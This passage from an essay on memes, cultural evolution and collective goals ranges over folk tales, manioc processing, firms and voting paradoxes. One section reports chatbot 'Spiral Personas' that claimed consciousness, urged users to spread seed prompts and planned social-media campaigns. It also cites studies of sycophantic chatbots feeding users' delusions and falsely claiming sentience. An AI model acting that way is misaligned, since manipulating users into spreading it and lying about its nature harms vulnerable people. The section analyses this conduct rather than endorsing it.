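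The premises also don't show that an idea has features that serve *only* its own spread. People pass on a good bread recipe because it makes good bread, so what helps the recipe spread also helps the baker. Customs can benefit the people who follow them even when nobody knows how. To find such a feature, we have to look for cases like the chain letter, where what helps the idea spread doesn't help the people who pass it on.

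### Copying or rebuilding

The second and third premises face a more serious problem. If each person who retells a story keeps 90% of its details, only 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of the details will survive twenty retellings. Cells copy DNA with far fewer errors. Selection can make up for some loss. If tellers drop one particular detail 10% of the time, versions with that detail can keep their share as long as people retell them about 11% more often than versions without it. But if a story has twenty such details, only 12% of retellings will keep them all, and people would have to retell the complete version more than eight times as often as the others for it to keep its share. Yet many folk tales remain recognisable for generations.

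The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people mostly rebuild stories rather than copy them. A listener picks up part of what she hears and fills in the rest from what she already knows and expects, so stories drift towards familiar forms, which Sperber called attractors.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a teller who has heard a certain detail passes it on 90% of the time, and the detail is so natural that half the tellers who haven't heard it add it themselves.

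| Retellings | Copying only | Rebuilding, detail in the original | Rebuilding, detail not in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 70% |
| 4 | 66% | 84% | 81% |
| 20 | 12% | 83% | 83% |

When each teller rebuilds the story, a detail is as common after twenty retellings as it would have been if the original had never contained it. The story is stable, but not because anyone inherited the detail from the first teller. Selection therefore has little effect, since tellers soon erase any differences between versions.

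Dawkins answered the fidelity problem in his foreword to Blackmore's book. If a line of children each copy the previous child's drawing of a Chinese junk, the picture soon becomes unrecognisable. If each child instead teaches the next to fold a paper junk, the last junk may be as good as the first, because a child who sees a slightly crooked fold understands that it should have been straight. In such cases people copy the instructions rather than the product, so small errors don't accumulate.

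Sperber replied that the child who straightens the fold supplies information that wasn't in what she saw. He counts one thing as a copy of another only if the first causes the second, the two are relevantly similar, and the second gets that similarity from the first. Laughter meets only the first two conditions. Hearing a neighbour laugh may make you laugh too, but you already knew how, so the sound triggered your laugh without providing a model for it. We can test for the third condition by removing the information from the source and checking whether it still appears in the result.

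Experimenters can run this test with a transmission chain, in which each person learns something from the previous person and passes it on to the next. In the best-known early example, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett (1932) had English students retell a Native American story. The students dropped parts they found strange and replaced canoes with boats. Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) ran a cleaner test. Each participant learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, and their guesses were then used to teach the next person. Some chains began with a rising straight line, and others with a falling line, a curve or random points. Nearly all ended with a rising line, so the learners had added a pattern that most of the originals lacked, as Sperber would expect.

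Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd (2002) showed that selection can act on ideas even when people rebuild them in each retelling. If a story has two familiar forms, or attractors, one where the hitchhiker is a ghost and one where he is a murderer, tellers may pull every version towards whichever is closer. The two forms then persist as reliably as two versions of a gene, and the one that people prefer to retell can spread. This argument requires more than one attractor, because a single attractor would explain the story's final form without selection.

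Language models make it easy to run many chains under the same conditions. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) asked ChatGPT to summarise and resummarise stories, and found that it favoured several kinds of content that people also favour, including threats, negative events and gender stereotypes. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had each model in a chain rewrite a text for the next. They measured changes in the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and examined how these changes depended on the original text, the instructions, and the type and size of model. The texts moved towards attractors, more strongly in toxicity than in length. Open-ended instructions had stronger effects than restrictive ones.

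In a chain like this, every text has exactly one successor, so a text that would otherwise be copied more often gains no advantage. The same is true of most chains with human participants. These experiments can therefore show how transmission changes a message, but not whether some messages spread at the expense of others.

### Disgusting stories and copied status updates

Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg (2001) tested whether emotion affects which urban legends spread. In their first study, people were more willing to pass on legends they found more disgusting, even after the researchers controlled for how true or useful the stories seemed. In the second, the researchers wrote three versions of each legend. In one legend, a man either saw a dead rat in his soft drink before drinking, saw it halfway through, or swallowed something lumpy and then found pieces of rat. People preferred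 to pass on the most disgusting versions. In the third study, legends with more disgusting themes appeared on more urban-legend websites.

The second study gives the best evidence that disgust itself makes people more willing to pass on a story, because only the disgusting part of each story changed, but it measured what people said they would do. The third measured actual spread, though the popular legends may have differed from the others in ways besides disgust. Together they support the fourth premise. They don't show that the legends have a goal, since "people like to tell disgusting stories" predicts all three results. If we knew only that a legend "wanted" to spread, we wouldn't know whether to expect more disgust or less.

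Lada Adamic and colleagues studied copying on a much larger scale in *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), using thousands of messages that Facebook users copied from one another's status updates between April 2009 and October 2011. One popular message said that nobody should die because they cannot afford health care, and asked those who agreed to post it as their status for the day. Users changed the wording as they copied it, sometimes to express the opposite political view and sometimes as a joke, as in a version about people who couldn't pay Jabba the Hutt.

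Versions further apart in the chain of copying differed more in their wording, as we would expect if people copied the message rather than rebuilding it each time. Some phrases gave messages an advantage and also turned up in otherwise unrelated messages. Groups of users tended to pass on the versions that suited their beliefs.

The popularity of different versions is weaker evidence of selection than it seems. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that the distribution closely resembled the predictions of a Yule process, in which versions that already have many copies gain new ones faster. This can happen even when all versions are equally catchy. Suppose one new post in ten introduces a change and the rest repeat an earlier post picked at random. About 53% of versions will appear only once, while a few become very common. The evidence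 for selection therefore comes from the phrases that helped messages spread and the audiences that preferred particular versions.

The conditions were also unusually good for memes. Copying and pasting is almost perfectly accurate, and users could edit the text before posting it. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations* points out that one-click sharing has since largely replaced this kind of copying. A shared post doesn't vary, so it can spread widely without evolving.

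### What became of memetics

Researchers who wanted to build a science of memes founded the *Journal of Memetics* in 1997. In 2002 the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds challenged memeticists to produce, among other things, a convincing case study in which the close analogy between memes and genes explained something that other approaches didn't. In the journal's last issue, in 2005, he concluded that memetics had failed to produce substantive results and called it a "short-lived fad". He objected to the close analogy with genes but not to evolutionary models of culture in general.

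The Facebook study is a good candidate for such a case, although it came nine years later and concerned messages that people copied word for word. Dennett continued to defend memes in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He thought words were the best examples, because speakers of a language fit what they hear to a small set of standard sounds, which corrects most errors of pronunciation. This answers the fidelity problem well for words, but not for stories or beliefs, which have no comparable set of standard parts. He also valued memes as a reminder that human customs, too, can show competence without comprehension, but that isn't the kind of result Edmonds had asked for.

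Theories of cultural evolution kept much of what Dawkins proposed without depending on his analogy between ideas and genes. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1985 that culture can evolve even if it has no discrete units and people copy one another inaccurately. In their models, people prefer some ideas for their content, and others because successful people or most of their neighbours hold them. Harmful ideas can also spread. Suppose people who want demanding careers have fewer children but are more likely to become teachers. If their pupils adopt their ambitions, small families can become common even though the people who want them leave fewer descendants. We can explain this by who learns from whom, without supposing that the ambition has any aim of its own.

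### Chatbot personas that ask users to spread them

In spring 2025, many people began posting messages online on behalf of chatbots that claimed to have become conscious. The researcher Adele Lopez described the wave that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after looking through hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. Most cases began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. The chatbots adopted personas that wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas. The wider movement became known as Spiralism. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, she estimated that it reached about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, though the number is uncertain.

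The posts themselves are well documented. Users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer files meant to preserve a particular one. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced such a persona. Adevărul's *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie* describes a request on Reddit for readers to spread the Spiral's message through books, scientific papers, videos and music. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, Lopez reported that about 30% of cases involved a project such as spreading seeds, founding an online community or campaigning for AI rights. She also decoded a conversation between two chatbots that included a plan for three short posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium.

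What the personas want is much less certain. Lopez considered several possibilities, including that the personas might be deliberately using people, or that the pattern might spread without anyone or anything intending it to, as a parasite does. She thought the second was the most likely. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that the pattern of text is what spreads and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could then sincerely express goodwill or distress because such expressions help the pattern spread. If so, we can't learn much about what the pattern does to people from the persona's claims or apparent feelings.

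Some evidence suggests that the chatbots rebuild these ideas without copying them. Lopez found users who were upset that other people had published "their" insights, apparently because their chatbots had independently produced the same themes. She later confirmed that GPT-4o would talk about the Spiral without any seed. Anthropic had also observed that its model Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards spiritual themes when talking to itself, sometimes with strings of spiral emojis. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* reports that people can induce a similar state in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Gemma's training data ends in August 2024, three months before the first case Lopez knows of, so it can't have learned the behaviour from Spiralist posts.

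By Sperber's test, then, a seed may be more like a laugh that sets off other laughs. People copy the seed word for word, as they copied chain letters, but the model supplies much of what follows. The result with Gemma would be less impressive if the prompts already contained the themes. An experimenter could give new models seeds that don't mention spirals, AI rights or spreading the message, and count how often each theme still appears.

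*Persona Parasitology* deserves credit for making predictions that could fail. It predicts that within about a year, different strains will specialise in different ways of spreading, such as long private relationships or rapid posting on Reddit. Requests for continuity and AI rights should persist, while arbitrary features such as alchemical symbols should drift. If companies suppress the personas, less recognisable ones should appear within months. The essay says that if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, that will count against strong selection.

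A comment below the essay suggests a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o's training had rewarded vaguely spiritual talk because some users found it engaging. If so, new cases should largely stop when GPT-4o goes. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, restored it within days, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By March, according to Lopez's update, about half the accounts she had been tracking had stopped posting about spirals since the first withdrawal, and TechRepublic describes a sharp fall after the final one. A parasite would also become rarer if its main host disappeared, so the fall alone doesn't show which explanation is right. But the essay also predicted specialised new strains, whereas press accounts from 2026 still describe much the same vocabulary and themes across different models. So far the evidence fits the simpler explanation better, although nobody has systematically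 compared old cases with new ones.

Other research explains how a chatbot might convince users even if its persona has no goals. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who revises her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires while talking to a chatbot biased towards agreeing with her. Even this user can become confident of something false. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and such messages were much more common in longer conversations. These people were not typical users, and the claims may have kept them talking or long conversations may have produced the claims. Sycophancy could explain why a chatbot endorses whatever its user already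 believes, but not why so many users end up with the same spirals.

To predict who will spread the messages, we also need to know what users believe. One commenter on Lopez's original post compared her account to a description of Christians that never mentions what Christianity teaches. Someone who thinks a conscious being is asking for help might understandably post its manifesto. Another commenter replied that the versions that spread best will claim to be sentient whether or not they are. Both points are reasonable, since the user's belief explains the posting, and the advantage of claiming sentience is a reason not to treat the claim as evidence of sentience.

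A persona that wanted to spread should change its methods when they fail. When moderators removed the posts from ordinary forums, some users created new forums for AI personas, which looks like such a change. But the users may have thought of this themselves, and a forum full of people who already have a persona is a poor place to find new users. SMARTmania reports that many accounts got almost no response and were in effect writing for a single reader. A better test would be to tell the chatbot that nobody is reading the posts and that a private letter to one sympathetic journalist would reach thousands. If the chatbot wants an audience, it should recommend the letter, whereas one that is merely writing in the style of a manifesto should keep writing manifestos.

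## Institutions: unintended functions and collective goals

A critic who says that a hospital wants long waiting lists might mean that the lists persist because they bring in extra funding, even though nobody planned this. That could be true even if everyone at the hospital hates the lists. Or she might mean that the hospital's board discussed the lists and decided to keep them long. This second claim implies that the hospital can form a judgement and act on it, which a meme can't do.

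The two claims can lead to different predictions. Suppose the government announces that from next year it will pay hospitals for the patients they treat instead of the patients on their waiting lists. A board that wants money can start shortening the lists at once. If the lists are long only because of the funding's effect, they should stay long until the payments change.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used a similar test in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1984) against some Marxists' claim that the state harms capitalists in the short run in order to help them in the long run. He argued that only beings with intentions can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. If the state survives because of what it does for capitalists, the early harm should weaken it before the benefits arrive. The test is useful but can mislead. A squirrel that buries nuts also gives up food now to eat later,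 and selection can favour the habit because squirrels often live long enough to benefit. An institution that can survive its early losses might acquire a costly practice in a similar way.

### How an unintended effect can explain a practice

The sociologist Robert Merton distinguished between manifest and latent functions. As Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, a practice's manifest functions are the effects that people acknowledge as its purpose, and its latent functions are effects that nobody intended or recognised. Merton's best-known example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi. Their manifest function is to bring rain, but they may also hold a scattered community together.

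Even if they do, it doesn't follow that the Hopi hold the ceremonies because of this effect. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster set out five conditions that must hold before a practice's benefit to some group can explain the practice:

1. The practice has the effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who carry out the practice don't intend the effect.
4. The group's members don't recognise the effect, or don't know that the practice causes it.
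5. The effect keeps the practice going, through a feedback that passes through the group.

If people intended or recognised the effect, their own reasons might be enough to explain what they do. The feedback is the hardest condition to establish. For the rain ceremonies, greater unity would have to make people more likely to hold the next ceremony, perhaps because villages that gave up the ceremonies broke apart. This feedback plays the same role as past selection does in explaining why animals have hearts.

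In a 1982 paper, Elster wrote that this kind of explanation has no place in the social sciences, because nothing in society corresponds to natural selection. A 2012 post on Greg's Philosophy Blog objected that Dawkins and Dennett had proposed such a counterpart in their theory of memes. Elster gave a better reason in Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986). He accepted that institutions adapt, but thought their circumstances usually change too fast for them to catch up. But the speed of change varies, and a method of preparing food may have to deal with the same poison for thousands of years.

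### Whether we need to know the mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we can know that a practice exists because of its effect before we know how the effect sustains it. Suppose the factories in an industry grow exactly when larger factories would produce more cheaply. We could reasonably conclude that they grow because growth cuts costs, without knowing whether managers planned it or competition drove smaller factories out of business. Similarly, someone who has never heard of oxygen can be certain that a match lit because somebody struck it.

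Cohen's explanations rest on a general law that whenever a practice would have a certain effect, the practice appears. On his account, the factories grew because the industry was already one in which growth would cut costs, so the explanation doesn't require an effect to come before its cause.

Cohen knew that a practice's usefulness doesn't always explain why the practice exists. He imagined ten communities without a religion, all close to falling apart. A prophet visits them, and one community adopts his teaching because its members like his looks. It survives and the other nine perish. The survivors needed a religion, but that isn't why they adopted one. The need for religion still helps to explain which communities survived, and therefore why every surviving community has a religion.

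Elster's main worry was that something else might cause both the practice and its benefit. In an example he took from the historian Paul Veyne, people under very unequal regimes in the ancient world tended to resign themselves to their position, which was useful to their rulers. Elster, following Veyne, thought that severe inequality caused both the resignation and its usefulness, because people find it easier to accept what they think they can't change. So even if people reliably resigned themselves whenever this would be useful to the rulers, the usefulness wouldn't explain the resignation. Elster conceded that Cohen's argument was hard to fault in principle, but in practice there are often too few cases to establish a law. He thought that the rise of capitalism, which Cohen most wanted to explain, had happened only once.

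Cohen is right that we don't need to know every step of the feedback. But we do need evidence that the practice depends on its effect, and a correlation isn't enough. The best evidence would come from cases in which the effect or the suspected common cause occurs without the other. If people in a very unequal society resigned themselves even where their rulers gained nothing from it, the benefit to rulers would be a poor explanation of their resignation.

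### Manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. A large dose makes people ill at once, and small doses over many years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make bitter manioc safe. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them into bread. The work takes about a quarter of their day. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of Henrich's account.

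They could avoid much of this work by growing low-cyanide cassava. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, note that the Tukanoans mainly grow high-cyanide varieties even though low-cyanide ones are available. Henrich points out that high-cyanide varieties stay productive in poor soils, partly because the cyanide keeps pests away.

Henrich argues that no cook could easily have worked out the whole method. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who tried shortcuts would conclude that boiling was enough. Her family might fall ill only years later, and she would have little reason to blame the manioc. He thinks the method developed because people copied the habits of healthier and more successful neighbours without knowing which habits mattered. If so, the two-day wait has a free-floating rationale.

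The early steps don't meet Elster's conditions, because cooks can see that these steps make manioc less bitter and prevent sickness. The two-day wait comes much closer to meeting them. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it kept falling, which benefits everyone who eats the bread, though nobody would notice the benefit from one meal to the next. But something has to keep the custom going. If 2% of families in each generation gave up the wait to save time, and none took it up again, a third of families would have stopped waiting after twenty generations.

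Henrich suggests that the feedback comes from better health. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin suggest a simpler source, the bread's taste. Dufour told them that fermentation during the wait gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a more bread-like texture, both of which the Tukanoans prefer. She added that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort". If cooks wait because the bread tastes better, the loss of cyanide may have nothing to do with why they wait.

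Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it, and propose offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. An experimenter could also give Tukanoan cooks safe, low-cyanide roots and a quick way of souring the dough. We would expect cooks who wait for the taste to stop waiting, and cooks who follow the tradition on faith to continue. Neither test would show whether better health had sustained the custom in the past. That would require evidence that families who waited were healthier and that others copied them for this reason.

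In a passage that the Catholic website New Liturgical Movement (2021) reprinted, Henrich considered whether the method is easy to discover after all. He replied that Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and long-term cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent. This is good evidence that the full method is hard to discover, but it doesn't show what has preserved it in the Amazon. It also counts against explaining the wait by a law of Cohen's kind, since the practice hasn't appeared everywhere it would be useful.

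People may also know more about the danger than Henrich's account suggests. A reader of Mercier and Morin's post quoted the doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. According to Rosling, everyone there knew cassava needed three days of processing, but after a bad harvest, poor farmers sold their processed cassava and ate raw roots from the fields. Mercier replied that the paralysis was probably a symptom of acute poisoning, and that such symptoms are much easier to connect with a meal.

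### Benefits without a known feedback

Henrich's account of caribou hunting in Labrador relies even more on conjecture. If hunters keep returning to places where they have found caribou, the animals can learn to avoid those places, so it may be better to choose at random. People are bad at choosing randomly because they see patterns where there are none. Traditionally, Naskapi hunters heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map. Henrich suggests that the cracks were probably random and might therefore have improved the hunt. He adds that hunters who discovered this might have stopped trusting the bones, so the ritual would work only as long as they didn't understand it. The explanation is ingenious, but it doesn't show that hunters who used the bones caught more caribou, or that the ritual persisted because they did.

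When wages rise, firms often introduce labour-saving machines. Some Marxists explained this by the interests of capitalists as a class, since machines reduce the demand for workers and so bring wages down again. Elster objected that capital is "not a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". It consists of separate firms, and an individual firm may have no incentive to do what benefits them all.

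Suppose 1,000 firms each pay £1 million a year in wages, and one of them buys a machine that replaces a tenth of its workers. Total demand for labour falls by 0.01%. If wages fall by the same percentage, the firm saves £90 on its remaining workers, and the other firms together save about £100,000. The firm also saves £100,000 by employing fewer people, so it will buy the machine if it costs less than that. It would never buy the machine just to save the £90.

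The two explanations make different predictions about a machine that costs £150,000 a year. Capitalists as a class would gain from it, because their total savings would be about £200,000, but the firm that bought it would lose nearly £50,000. We should expect firms to buy such machines if capitalists act on their common interest, but not if each firm is only cutting its own costs. Firms could in principle agree to share the expense, but then we could look for the agreement. Elster noted that nobody had suggested that capitalists choose labour-saving technology as an organised group.

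### Whether competition makes firms maximise profit

Competition between firms is a more promising source of feedback. Cohen imagined managers who build bigger factories for prestige and survive because big factories happen to be cheaper to run. Armen Alchian had already used this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) to answer the complaint that economists usually assume firms maximise their profits, though managers rarely know enough to do so. He dropped the assumption and treated the economy as a process that "adopts" some of the things firms try. Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian* summarises his view as being that the firms that survive will be those whose managers came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design".

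Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, but they look as if they had planned ahead. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers start moving again, and the pattern of traffic changes without anyone choosing a new route. An observer who assumed that travellers want to stay near petrol would predict this change, but she would be wrong if nobody had taken the second road.

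*One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that some economists admire Alchian's paper as an evolutionary alternative to the usual theory of the firm, while others admire it as a defence of that theory. Milton Friedman took the second view in 1953. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could. He argued that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profits, because firms that didn't come close to doing so would be unlikely to stay in business for long. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (2014), Manne and Zywicki similarly argue that economists can make useful predictions by assuming this, even though real firms cannot maximise profits.

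In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter found that the argument needs several further assumptions. Firms have to keep the habits that made them profitable, or this year's success won't carry over to the next. Profitable firms have to expand, though their owners might prefer to spend the money. And competition can only favour the best method already in use. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson added that competition tests a firm's habits only in conditions that have occurred, so it gives us little reason to expect firms to respond well to new ones.

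For example, suppose a shop always charges 50% more than an item costs it. If the shop loses *e*% of its sales whenever it raises its price by 1%, the most profitable price is

cost × *e* ÷ (*e* − 1)

When *e* is 3, the most profitable price is one and a half times the cost, so the shop's habit of adding 50% happens to maximise its profit. If its costs rise by 10%, it raises its price by 10%, just as a profit-maximiser would. Then a rival opens nearby and *e* rises to 5. The most profitable price is now only 25% above cost, but the shop keeps adding 50% and earns about a fifth less than it could. "It maximises profit" and "it adds 50%" both predict how the shop responds to higher costs, but only "it adds 50%" predicts how it responds to the rival. The shop still makes money, so it could keep doing this for years.

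Even when competition favours better firms, it can be slow to displace worse ones. If well-run firms grow by 5% a year and badly run firms by 2%, and each group starts with half the market, the badly run firms will still have a tenth of it after 76 years. Chad Syverson (2004) found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Some of that gap may reflect differences in prices or errors in measurement, but a field experiment in India avoided much of these problems. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave some plants in large textile firms several months of free management consulting. In the first year, productivity in these plants rose by 17% compared with plants that received much less help.

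Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners mostly hadn't known about the better methods or hadn't believed they would pay. Competition hadn't driven the badly managed firms out, partly because well-managed firms didn't expand much, which is the difficulty Winter had pointed out. Owners trusted only relatives to run their plants, and the number of men in the owner's family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

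We should therefore expect firms to act as if they maximised profit mainly when the same conditions keep recurring, mistakes quickly become expensive, and better firms can easily expand. A broker who quotes prices for the same shares all day is more likely to act this way than a family textile firm. We can also assume profit maximisation to predict how an industry will change over many years, for example by moving towards cheaper fuel. Finding out what rules managers follow is usually a better way to predict how their particular firm will respond to something new next month.

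### Three judges and one verdict

The managers of a firm may also meet, vote and commit the firm to a decision. People who say that such an organisation wants something may mean a judgement it reached through its own procedure. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found a problem with such procedures by considering a three-judge court. Under the law, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

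| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Most of the judges think there was a contract, and most think the defendant broke it, but most also think he isn't liable. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and then infer liability from the results.

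The problem isn't limited to majority voting. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can count every member equally, treat every statement in the same way, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. In the judges' case, three statements have exactly two supporters each: "there was a contract", "he broke it" and "he is not liable". Such a procedure would have to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the court would then hold that the defendant is liable even though there was no contract and no breach.

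In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that a group can't always stay consistent if it settles each question by counting its members' views on it. For example, if a three-judge court votes separately on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, the court can hold him liable even though two of the judges think he isn't. So the court's view on liability isn't a simple function of the judges' views on liability. List and Pettit think that a group with a procedure for keeping its judgements consistent and acting on them can be an agent in its own right.

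This helps us predict what the court will do next. Suppose it has found the defendant liable and now has to decide whether he should pay compensation. If we went by the judges' personal opinions, we might predict that he will pay nothing, because two of them think he owes nothing. If we instead treat the court as having judged him liable and as trying to be consistent, we will predict that it orders him to pay.

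An individualist can reply that the court has no view beyond what the three judges think and do. Anyone who knows all nine answers in the table and the voting procedure can work out the verdict. List and Pettit accept this. They claim only that a group's view on one question may depend on what its members think about several, not that the group has a mind separate from its members. The individualist is right about what produces the verdict, but this doesn't settle which description is more useful. We may be able to find out all nine answers for a court with three judges, but for an organisation with thousands of members it is much easier to read its rules and past decisions, which may still apply after most of the members have left.

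The individualist has a stronger case when members use the procedure for their own ends. If Judge B cares most about the defendant winning, she can vote that there was no valid contract. Only Judge A then accepts the contract, and the defendant wins. We could predict this from Judge B's goal but not from the court's earlier judgements. In Roemer's collection, Elster noted that the decisions of trade unions and firms may not be rational because they may result from internal bargaining, and that many students of politics presume that groups are irrational. Attributing a goal to an organisation therefore works best when its members have reasons to follow its procedures even when they dislike the result. Judges who might face an appeal, or employees who might lose their jobs, often have such reasons.

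### When the members' goals don't add up

Some groups can't form a consistent goal by voting even when all their members are honest and rational. Suppose a town council has enough money for one project, and its three councillors rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | School | Road | Park |
| Councillor B | Road | Park | School |
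| Councillor C | Park | School | Road |

When a council is choosing between a school, a road and a park, one majority may prefer the school to the road, another the road to the park, and another the park to the school. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the chair holds a vote between the school and the road, and then puts the winner against the park, the park wins. If she starts with the road and the park, the school wins, and if she starts with the park and the school, the road wins. To predict the result, we need to know the order of the votes, and asking what the council wants doesn't help. A honeybee swarm does much better, since the order in which scouts find the sites makes little difference to its choice.

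Such cycles needn't be common. If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line and every voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If the council were choosing the size of a budget, the middle councillor's favourite would beat any other. We could then predict the council's choice well by saying that it wants a budget of about £2 million, even if the chair changed the order of the votes.

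The goals of buyers in a market, like those of voters, may not combine into a single collective goal. Ann and Ben each have £12 to spend on apples and bread. Ann buys six apples first and spends the rest on bread, while Ben buys six loaves first and spends the rest on apples.

| | Apples £2, loaves £1 | Apples £1, loaves £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 apples | 6 apples, 3 loaves |
| Ben | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 6 loaves |
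| Together | 9 apples, 6 loaves | 6 apples, 9 loaves |

Ann and Ben are each consistent, but together they don't behave like one rational buyer with £24. When apples cost £2, they bought nine apples and six loaves, although six apples and nine loaves would have cost only £21. When apples cost £1, they bought six apples and nine loaves, although nine apples and six loaves would have cost only £21. No consistent preference between the two baskets would explain both choices. They also bought more apples when apples were more expensive.

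Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a far more general result about people who start with some goods and trade them for others. If there are at least as many people as goods, and no price is close to zero, the difference between what people want to buy and what they have to sell can respond to prices in almost any way. It still has to change without sudden jumps and depend only on relative prices, and everyone's purchases have to be worth as much as their sales. Beyond that, we can infer almost nothing about how the whole market will respond from the fact that every buyer is rational.

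The theorem shows what is possible, because it lets us choose any tastes and possessions for the buyers. Demand in real markets may be more regular. If everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way, the market responds to prices like a single rational buyer. Ann and Ben don't meet this condition, since at most prices Ann would spend an extra pound on bread and Ben on apples. Economists who want to treat a market as one buyer therefore need evidence about how people's spending changes with their income.

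Demand can also fall when the price rises without the market having a goal. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that this would happen even if people spent their money at random. Someone who divides £12 at random between apples and bread will spend £6 on apples on average, which buys six apples at £1 each but three at £2.

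## Why people see purpose and agency where there is none

A shopkeeper who loses sales whenever she raises a price might conclude that her customers are trying to teach her a lesson, even if they are spending at random. Psychologists have studied two tendencies that could lead to mistakes like hers. Promiscuous teleology is the readiness to accept purposes for things that have none, such as rocks and clouds. Agency detection is the perception or inference that an agent is present or responsible, and it goes wrong when a walker mistakes a moving branch for a person. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, since a child who thinks rocks are pointy for a purpose need not think that an agent is nearby.

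### Pointy rocks

In the 1990s the psychologist Deborah Kelemen began asking American children why natural things are as they are. *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world* (Kelemen, 2003) describes how she repeated one of these studies in London. An experimenter explained how water droplets form clouds and asked each child to think like a scientist. The child then saw pictures of prehistoric animals and of non-living things from the same period, including a pointy rock, and chose between two explanations of each feature. One was always physical, for example that the rocks were pointy "because bits of stuff piled up for a long time". The other gave a purpose, which for some children benefited the rock, by stopping animals from sitting on it and smashing it, and for others benefited animals, which could scratch themselves on the rock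 when they itched.

The table shows how often each group chose the purpose. Someone who picked at random would choose it 50% of the time.

| | Animal's feature, benefits the animal | Non-living thing, benefits itself | Non-living thing, benefits others |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, age 7 | 77% | 66% | 69% |
| American, age 8 | 72% | 75% | 69% |
| American, age 10 | 75% | 41% | 47% |
| American adults | 67% | 9% | 13% |
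| British, age 7 | 69% | 53% | 66% |
| British, age 8 | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| British, age 10 | 81% | 59% | 53% |

Adults accepted purposes for animals' necks and skin but almost never for rocks and ponds, while the younger children barely distinguished between the two. Kelemen chose Britain because it is much less religious than the United States, so British children hear less about a creator who made things for a purpose. Their answers about non-living things were still much like the American children's.

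The children's preference for purposes was fairly weak. Each group had 16 members, who answered two questions of each kind about non-living things, so the British eight-year-olds' 63% is 20 answers out of 32. The results are better evidence that children fail to reject purposes than that they strongly favour them. The children also had to pick one of two answers. But when Kelemen asked preschool children in an earlier study what various things were for, she told them they could say "nothing", and they still gave nearly everything a purpose.

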